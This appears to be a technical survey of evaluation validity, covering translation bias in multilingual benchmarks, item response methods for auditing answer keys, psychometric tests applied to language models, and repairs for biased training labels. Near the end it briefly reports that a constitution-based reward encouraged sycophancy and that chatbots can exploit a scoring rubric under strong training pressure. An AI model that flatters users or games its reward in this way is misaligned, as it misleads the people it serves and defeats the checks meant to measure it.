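|---|---|---|
| Tested items with significant DIF relative to English, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average size of the shift, in log odds | 1.14 | 1.50 |
| Languages with the most DIF | Swahili and Telugu | Swahili |

A shift of 1.14 would raise a 50% chance of success to 76% or lower it to 24%. Across both benchmarks, Dhar and colleagues report an average shift of about 22 percentage points, and 38 points for flagged items.

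The percentages leave out the anchors, which are the most stable items. If no anchor has DIF, the 48.3% of the 187 tested mathematics items with DIF make up about 36% of all 250. The average shifts also include some noise, since an estimated difference is never exactly zero. Global MMLU has larger shifts than MGSM but fewer significant ones, which suggests its estimates are noisier.

Dhar and colleagues recommend science questions as more stable because their order of difficulty agreed best across languages. But STEM questions had the highest DIF rate of the six subject areas in Global MMLU (45.1%), and humanities questions had the lowest (23.5%). Items that differ widely in difficulty can keep much the same order even if many of them become easier or harder in another language, so comparing ranks can't replace testing the items for DIF.

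The DIF test covered only difficulty. On MGSM, agreement between languages, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination, so the items probably show non-uniform DIF as well.

### Can stable anchors hide a biased translation?

Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from particular items rather than a language as a whole. But their test, like any DIF test, can't detect a bias that all the items share. If stilted Swahili made all 250 problems harder by the same amount, every model would just look less able in Swahili.

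The anchors may also be unsound because the measure of stability pools all the languages. An item that ranks 50th in English and 100th in all ten translations has a standard deviation of about 14 places, compared with an average of 48.5 for MGSM. It would probably qualify as an anchor, even though it moved 50 places between English and the translations, which is the comparison that matters. If several such items moved in the same direction, they would distort the scale for everything else.

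The easiest and hardest items also tend to keep their ranks because they have less room to move. Their difficulties are hard to estimate precisely because nearly every model gets the easiest items right and the hardest ones wrong.

Choosing anchors by their content, as with the Innsbruck exam, would be safer. Problems that consist mostly of numerals and equations are good candidates, as are items that bilingual teachers have judged equally hard in both languages.

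### Bad translation or weak command of the language

Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found faults in MGSM itself. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but 80.0% in French. Part of the gap came from the scoring program, which assumed English number formats and could misread a French answer such as "2.000", meaning two thousand. A better program raised the French score to 90.0%. Correcting the questions as well raised it to 98.4%, against 99.6% in English. One German translation dropped the "not" from a question about how many girls were not in the Girl Scouts.

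Gemma 3 27B had an even larger apparent weakness in Bengali, where it scored 45.2%. It often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the program didn't handle. After both corrections it scored 91.2%.

The corrections nearly closed the gap for the strongest models tested, but the procedure partly ensured this result. The researchers retranslated questions that most strong models had failed, and repeated or reworded the translations if the models still failed. The procedure also missed some errors that models could work around, including a "Tuesday" that had become "Thursday", which the researchers found only by hand. The improvement from reading numbers correctly isn't circular in this way.

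Smaller models still showed a gap between languages with the corrected questions and scoring. Gemma 3 12B scored 97.2% in English and 85.2% in Swahili, which looks like a real weakness in Swahili. Dhar and colleagues tested models of roughly this size on the original MGSM, so the items they flagged probably reflect both benchmark errors and real model weaknesses.

To tell whether the item or the models' command of the language is at fault, an auditor can give both versions of a flagged item to fluent bilingual people. If these people also do worse on the translation, the item is at fault. If only the models do worse, and weaker models most of all, the likely cause is their command of the language. Gaps in a model's vocabulary can also produce differential item functioning (DIF), for example when it knows everyday Swahili but not the word for a fraction. Such an item is biased if the test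 is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, but not if it is meant to measure how well the model can help a Swahili-speaking student.

### Answer format and the correct option

Nobody has to name the groups in advance to find items that favour some models. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their latent space model adds a distance to the Rasch model:

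logit P(model m answers item i correctly) = θ_m + β_i − ‖z_m − w_i‖,

where β_i is the item's easiness, and z_m and w_i are the positions of the model and the item on a two-dimensional map. For a given ability and easiness, a model is more likely to answer nearby items correctly. Items that favour the same models therefore end up close together.

Within several tasks, the items separated into groups by their correct answer. In Web of Lies, which asks yes-or-no questions, the model BgGPT got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. BgGPT seems to have answered "Yes" to everything and Hebrew-Gemma "No", yet their scores were similar, at 49% and 51%. On the Navigation task, where 145 of the 250 correct answers are "No", the same answers would give scores of 42% and 58%, a difference due entirely to the mix of correct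 answers.

The scoring method also affects how strongly items with the same correct option cluster. An evaluator can compare the probabilities a model gives to option labels, such as "(B)", or to the full text of the options. In a separate test of 18 models on four benchmarks, scoring the labels produced stronger clustering than scoring the full text, even though the prompt was identical. A preference for particular letters can't fully explain this, because when the researchers reassigned the labels, the models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same letter only 19% of the time. The options stayed in the same positions, however, so a preference for certain positions remains possible.

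Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model's score was affected by doing better or worse on items with particular correct answers. A version of Phi-3-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1 got almost the same number of items right (3,253 and 3,239). Leaving out the estimated effect moved Phi from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. The median change in rank across models was 61 places, or 22 when the effect could vary by task.

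The adjusted ranking may not be fairer. The main adjustment centres a model's effects so that all 41 answer categories count equally, but 17 of these are numbers from one counting task that makes up only 4% of the items. Some of the changes in ranking may therefore come from giving rare answers more weight. DeepSeek's estimated effects were positive for the counting answers and strongly negative for "Yes" and "No". In the separate test, adjusting the label-based scores also made the ranking of 17 models less like the one from scoring the options' text, with the correlation falling from 0.98 to 0.88. An evaluator can use the adjustment to see which models' scores depend on answer format, but should report the unadjusted ranking beside it.

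### Finding wrong answer keys

On a sound item, abler models should be more likely to match the key. If they are less likely to match it, the key may be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a test, using 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Their item response model is

P(model m matches the key on item i) = c_i + (d_i − c_i) · σ(a_i(θ_m − b_i)),

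where c_i is the chance of a match for a very weak model and d_i is the chance for a very strong one. They first estimated the models' abilities from items that mostly followed the expected pattern. Then they fitted each item twice, with d_i fixed at 1 and at 0, and flagged it if the second version fitted better.

Among the 200 items with the strongest evidence, 95% of those with a clear verdict were mislabelled. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were either mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Some benchmark builders used mechanical rules to decide which answer was better, and others copied errors from older benchmarks. In one item, the answer labelled as better included the claim that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

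GPT-5.4 produced these verdicts by weighing the judgements of several strong models. The test and the check therefore both depend on strong models' judgements. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten most capable models rejected the keyed answer, had 91.5% precision in its top 200, so the item response model added only a little.

Review by human experts gives this kind of audit more independent support. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used correlations between items to choose 50 suspect questions per benchmark for expert review. In GSM8K, the source of MGSM's problems, the reviewer found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed.

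An auditor should not change an answer key just because models give a different answer, since models can make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models sometimes gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question when the key had a different one, which could mean either a faulty key or a shared mistake. Land and Bikel therefore treat the items they flag as a list for review.

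In their audit, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the answer key on 78% of the flagged items in preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, this difference would add about two points to the model's score even if it were no better than the others at recognising good answers.

The model may have seen the benchmark's labels, or similar ones, among the 40 million preference pairs it was trained on. Its developers may also have optimised it too closely for public benchmarks. Land and Bikel can't tell which happened, because the training data isn't public and a model could also develop the same labelling habits independently. They found no comparable agreement with wrong answer keys on factual questions.

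### Do tests made for people measure the same thing in models?

Sühr and colleagues argue that a test validated on people may not measure the same trait in a language model. Their main example is a personality item that asks whether the respondent is inventive. Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring the loadings shows that the trait explains 36% of the variation in people's answers and 6% in GPT-4's. An earlier paper, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), also found substantially different loadings.

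This comparison is weaker than it looks, because running one model 100 times is more like giving one person the test 100 times than testing 100 people. Loadings in human samples describe how people differ, and random variation between runs need not follow the same pattern, even in a model with a humanlike personality. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable.

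A model that agrees with every item can still have an average score that looks human. Suppose it chooses 4 out of 5 for both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet". After reversing the second item, the scores are 4 and 2, which average 3, close to typical human scores. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites research that found this tendency to agree in three models, by as much as 1.5 points on the scale.

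Comparing many models avoids the problem of repeated runs. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models. A single component explained 47.1% of the variation in questionnaire scores between models. Models that scored high on it tended to agree more with items about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones. A difference in "empathy" scores may therefore partly reflect how readily each model claims to have feelings. The researchers derived the questionnaire scores from the pattern of the models' answers instead of the usual human scoring, so the 47.1% doesn't apply directly to ordinary trait scores.

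A questionnaire may be useful even if it doesn't measure a human trait. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models five times in both Chinese and English. The answers were consistent enough to identify the model, though the researchers do not claim that it has a human personality. But a model that always agrees would also give consistent answers, so researchers still need to show that the profiles predict behaviour outside the questionnaire.

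For ability tests, the best reply is machine learning researcher Moritz Hardt's argument that benchmarks are valuable because they rank models, whatever trait they measure. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, accuracies changed but the ranking of models held up. Sühr and colleagues accept this, but add that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data.

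A proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it, so an exam score fairly summarizes how a test-taker did on the questions asked. Invariance matters when someone uses the score to predict anything else. A lawyer who passes the bar exam probably has other skills that the exam doesn't test, but the same score is much weaker evidence that a language model has those skills.

Invariance can also fail between models. MMLU, the English benchmark behind Global MMLU, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a ten-point improvement in law raises the average over all questions nearly six times as much as one in chemistry. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that most benchmarks on one leaderboard seemed to measure a similar property, which might suggest a general ability. Sühr and colleagues point out that this common factor could instead be the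 amount of computing used in training.

### Related models and standard errors

The usual standard errors for item response models assume that test-takers are drawn independently from a population, but AI models are often closely related. Many of the about 4,500 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are adapted from a few base models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to share wrong answers if they came from the same developer, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. Two Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

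A set of 102 models with an average correlation of only 0.05 counts as about 17 independent models, so the standard error should be about 2.5 times as large as the usual formula gives. The calculation is the same as for LLM judges with correlated errors.

Another dependence has the opposite effect when comparing languages. The same models answer both versions of an item, so errors in its two estimated difficulties may partly cancel. A formula that treats the estimates as independent then overstates the uncertainty. Without knowing which effect is larger, one can't tell whether the 48.3% figure for significant DIF on MGSM is too high or too low.

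An auditor can deal with both by resampling whole families of models, keeping each model's answers in all languages together. This needs a reasonable number of families. Splitting the models into random halves is a poor check because models in one half have relatives in the other. Resampling questions, as *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) did with variants of a single base model, measures the uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of models.

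Linguists have the same difficulty because related languages share features through common descent. They have developed ways to sample unrelated languages and to measure how much of a pattern follows the family tree, as *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) explains. Model auditors could use these methods where developers disclose the base model.

Nobody drew the models at random, and even a perfect correction for relatedness would not fix that. Luo and colleagues' estimate of the effect of scoring labels rose from 0.063 to 0.091 when they added one small model to the other 17. Dhar and colleagues left out all large models, which had the smallest language gaps on the corrected MGSM. Auditors should therefore describe their findings as results for the models tested, and check whether they hold after dropping each model family in turn.

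## What to do when a label fails the test

A developer whose label fails can replace it, combine it with other labels, correct it using each group's error rates, rewrite the question raters answer, change the model's inputs, or make weaker claims about the score. The choice depends mostly on why the label failed. Li and colleagues distinguish labels that record a different concept, labels that measure the right concept with unequal error across groups, and labels from people whose judgements disfavour a group.

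| What the tests found | Repair to try first | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The label records a different concept, as cost does for illness | Replace it or combine it with other labels | Another measure for the training cases |
| The label records the right concept with unequal error | A better instrument, or a correction with group-specific error rates | Gold labels from every group |
| Raters interpret the question differently | Rewrite the question and collect new ratings | Raters' time, and another round of tests |
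| The label is biased, but no better data exist | Change the model's inputs or narrow the claim | Knowledge of what the construct depends on |

### Matching the repair to the fault

Replacing the label is the best repair for a concept gap because no correction can recover information the label never contained. Two patients with the same bills may differ in health, and adjusting the bills won't show which is sicker. The label swap in the hospital audit was possible only because the hospital also had diagnoses for the patients in its training data.

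Combining labels helps if their biases partly cancel. Suppose one measure understates need in group B by 20% and another overstates it by 10%. An average that gives the second measure twice the weight has no bias for group B. But the developer needs gold labels to know those percentages. And if both measures understated need by 20%, any average of them would too.

Unequal error is easier to correct. In the earlier example, the label's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.90 in group A, but 0.70 and 0.95 in group B. A model that learned this label perfectly would give a person with a 50% chance of illness a score of 0.50 in A but only about 0.38 in B. Adjusting the scores for each group's error rates brings both back to 0.50. This works if, within each group, the label's errors depend only on whether the person is ill. If the label mainly misses mild cases, the correction will be too large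 for some people and too small for others.

Without gold labels, a developer can still state assumptions about how the label might be wrong. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes a programming language for expressing such assumptions, for example that past decisions were always right for one group and sometimes wrong for the other. The result depends on how accurate the assumption is, so it makes sense to try several.

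If groups of raters interpret a question differently, correcting for error rates treats one group's reading as a mistake, which it may not be. It is better to ask a clearer question. In Li and colleagues' experiment on offensive tweets, the trusted labels came from workers who were told to judge each tweet in context, not by whether it contained particular words. That matters for African American English, in which some words that outsiders find offensive are not offensive. But a new question won't help if the raters themselves are biased. Li and colleagues cite research in which people with more sexist attitudes were less likely to notice gender bias in image search results.

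Narrowing the claim about what the model predicts is the easiest option, and sometimes the only honest one. A hospital could rename its "risk" score "expected cost" and use it only for budgeting. This works only if the hospital also stops staff from using the score to choose patients.

### More data with the same label

Collecting more data, a common response to an unfair model, widened the true gap between men and women in Li and colleagues' census experiment (see the first section). This happened because high recorded incomes were much rarer among women. A model that predicts a low income for everybody is correct for 90% of women but only two-thirds of men, so it appears to serve men worse.

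The researchers had to change the labels of about a fifth of all women to give women the same success rate as men on the simulated construct. A model that learned the recorded incomes perfectly would then misclassify about a fifth of the women and none of the men. Training on more recorded labels tends to bring a model closer to this pattern of errors.

Some data collection methods that are meant to help make this worse. Adaptive sampling, one of the five that Li and colleagues tested, often takes its next examples from whichever group the model currently predicts less accurately. When accuracy was measured against recorded income, that group was men. Comparing the methods by the recorded labels was also misleading. Uncertainty sampling, which requests labels for the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, appeared to be the fairest of the five by the recorded labels but was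 the least fair by the simulated ones. The same reversal occurred with the tweets.

The census result is weaker evidence about what better labels would achieve. The researchers chose at random which women's labels to change, so nothing in the data distinguishes those women from the others with low incomes. Even a model trained on the simulated labels would misclassify most of the women whose labels were changed, and much of the gap would remain.

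Ceccon and colleagues tested whether including a disadvantaged group in the training data still helps that group when its labels are biased. They measured the gap between groups in true positive rate, which is how often the model gives a favourable prediction to people whose recorded label is favourable. In the census data, men were ahead by 8 points with the training labels as recorded. The gap grew to 21 points when the researchers switched a fifth of women's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. It was also 21 points when they removed all the women from the training data, so the switched labels cancelled the whole benefit of including women.

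When a fifth of the favourable labels were switched, leaving the group out produced a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons than including it did. But most of the differences were small, and only one was larger than its standard deviation. In that comparison, between married and unmarried people, leaving out the unmarried reduced the gap by 13 points. Leaving them out also reduced the gap by 7 points when no labels were switched, so biased labels explain only part of the benefit.

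The evidence therefore doesn't support excluding groups as a general rule, and Ceccon and colleagues warn against using it as an excuse to neglect inclusion. More usefully, they advise reserving scarce, carefully labelled data from a disadvantaged group for testing, where it can reveal a problem that more training data would hide.

### More features with the same label

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that giving a model more information can make its predictions worse when the label is a proxy, using the example of arrests as a proxy for offending. Normally, more information improves predictions or at least does no harm.

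Suppose the average person in each of two neighbourhoods commits six offences a year. Police make an arrest for half the offences in the heavily policed neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. From one year to the next, each person's offending moves halfway towards the average. Now compare two people, one from each neighbourhood, who each had two arrests last year.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
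|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences last year | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences next year | 5 | 7 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.75 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives these two people the same score. Adding the neighbourhood improves its predictions of arrests, but the model then ranks the person from the heavily policed area as the greater risk, even though that person will probably commit fewer offences.

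The general result compares the two models' squared errors, both measured against the construct. Let R_X be the prediction from features X, and R_XZ the prediction when the model also has feature Z. Then

error of R_XZ − error of R_X = E[Var(R_XZ | X)] − 2·E[Cov(R_XZ, Y\* | X)].

The variance term can't be negative, so the model is better without Z if Z changes the predictions and, among people with the same X, those changes are unrelated to the construct or go in the wrong direction. In particular, a single feature that enters the model linearly is better left out if, with the other features held constant, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the construct, or the reverse.

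A feature that predicts the construct itself may still be worth keeping. If people in the heavily policed neighbourhood averaged 12 offences instead of six, the person there would be expected to commit eight offences next year, and using the neighbourhood would rank the two people correctly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied records of 25,918 felony arrests from a US county, but had to simulate the offending. They found that including the neighbourhood helped under some assumptions about how it was related to crime and not under others.

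The developer can measure a feature's correlation with the proxy but not with the construct. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting true labels for a subset of cases, which may be enough for choosing features even if it is too small for training a model. They also advise caution with features that have no direct connection to the risk. If the proxy differs from the construct only by independent random noise, the usual advice to include more information still holds.

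### Restricting the model to a rubric

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* offers a practical way to decide which information to keep. An embedding represents a document as a list of numbers. Standard text embeddings come from a neural network, and their numbers have no assigned meaning. In a rubric embedding, each number is a score on a criterion that experts consider relevant, such as an applicant's grade in calculus or the strength of a recommendation.

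The researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as the true labels, then created biased labels by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting b from women's. To measure a model's bias, they rewrote each application with male and then female names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared its predictions for the two versions.

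If the bias B in the label depends only on gender, a model that has learned the biased label perfectly has

bias = bias with true labels + (E[B | male] − E[B | female]) × Δπ.

Δπ is the average rise in the probability that the applicant is male, as inferred from the embedding, when the application is rewritten from female to male. It measures how strongly the embedding reveals gender. For the standard embeddings Δπ was 0.91, so with b = 1 the label adds 2 × 0.91 = 1.82 points of bias. If an embedding didn't respond to the rewriting, Δπ would be zero and the label would add no bias by this measure.

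A model could identify an applicant's gender from the standard embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%, compared with 61.7% from rubric embeddings with 396 criteria (50% is chance). When the researchers admitted the top 20% of applicants by predicted score, the standard model admitted almost no women at b = 2.5. The rubric model admitted the most gender-balanced classes, with the highest true scores, at every level of bias. It predicted the biased label less accurately than the standard model but the true label more accurately, which is consistent with the theory about extra features.

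Three other repairs worked less well:

- **Redaction** removes names, pronouns and other explicit cues. A model could still infer gender from the redacted text with an AUC of 81.3%, so it could still learn to favour men.
- **Orthogonalisation** removes whatever in the embedding is correlated with gender. This pushes the model towards admitting equal shares of men and women, even if one group is better qualified.
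- **Marginalisation** averages the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. The standard model slightly favoured the female versions when trained on the true labels, probably to make up for relevant information missing from the embedding. Averaging removed that advantage and penalised qualified women.

Redaction and marginalisation also pass the rewriting test by construction, so passing it proves little. The test detects whether a decision responds to names and pronouns, but a biased label can affect decisions in other ways.

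The rubric had an advantage in this experiment because the researchers based it on the scoring guide that the admissions officers used to produce the "true" scores. First-year grades in quantitative courses provide a more independent check. Rubric models again selected better students than standard embeddings did, but this check covers only people who were admitted and enrolled.

A rubric also can't remove a bias that acts through its own criteria. When the researchers rewarded business, economics and engineering majors, most of whom were men, the rubric model still passed the rewriting test and admitted more women than the standard model. But because the majors were in the rubric, the model learned to give them too much weight, and the quality of its classes fell as the reward grew, eventually below the standard model's.

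In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to reward models. They turned the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. When the preference labels were gender-biased, standard reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the criteria-based rewards reproduced much less of it.

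The weights are also visible, so a developer can change them. Gaebler and colleagues found that their fitted reward encouraged sycophancy, and that penalising sycophancy made the trained models much less sensitive to users' stated opinions. But the language model that scores the criteria is an LLM judge and may treat groups differently. A chatbot can also learn to exploit a rubric when training pushes hard for high scores. In the steering experiments, Gaebler and colleagues fine-tuned models on the best of a fixed set of answers, which gives the models less opportunity to exploit the rubric than reinforcement learning would.

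### Limits on using group membership

Testing a label for bias and correcting it with group-specific error rates both require knowing which group each case belongs to. Often nobody has recorded this, and estimating it weakens the test. Suppose two equally large groups have the same prevalence, and the label's sensitivity is 0.90 in one and 0.70 in the other. If the auditor's guesses about group membership are right 80% of the time in each group, the measured sensitivities will be about 0.86 and 0.74, and the measured gap will be 12 points instead of 20.

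There is also legal risk, which depends on how the developer uses group membership. Using it to test a label is the least contentious, using it to correct training labels is less settled, and giving it to the model as an input for individual decisions is the riskiest. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* leaves gender out of its models because US admissions systems probably can't legally include it, and suggests that orthogonalisation might also count as illegal balancing.

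The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. The new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets providers of high-risk systems "exceptionally process special categories of personal data" where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, providers may do this only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and they must limit re-use, keep the data secure and delete it once the bias has been corrected. Article 4a also extends the permission to other providers and deployers.

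Even when a provider is allowed to process the data, discrimination law determines whether its model may treat people differently by group. The deletion rule also makes repeated testing harder, because a provider may have to collect the sensitive data again for each later check. Providers are now under less pressure to test. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

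US credit regulation has moved further in that direction. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes an April 2026 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that effectively ends liability for disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than another, as a biased label can even if the model doesn't use race. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, so a lender might see less legal risk in leaving the label alone than in using race to correct it. The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the Act.

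### Testing the repaired label

A developer who chooses a repair because it looked best on a set of gold labels can't use the same labels to show that it worked. Suppose ten candidate repairs would each leave a true gap of 10 points in sensitivity, and the developer estimates each gap from 62 ill people per group. Each estimate has a standard error of about 7 points. If the estimates were independent, the chance that at least one repair would appear to have a gap of less than 2.5 points would be about two in three. Estimates from the same people are correlated, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

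A new label can also change what people record. If diagnoses instead of bills determine who gets a place in a care programme, doctors have a reason to record more diagnoses, and well-staffed clinics may do so first. The developer therefore needs gold labels for cases from every group that arose after the change, and should use them to check both the label and the model's decisions.

The retest usually needs more gold labels than the first test, because a successful repair leaves a smaller gap to detect. To distinguish sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.85, the developer needs about 685 ill people per group, compared with 62 for 0.90 and 0.70. If 30% of people are ill, that means randomly sampling nearly 2,300 people per group.
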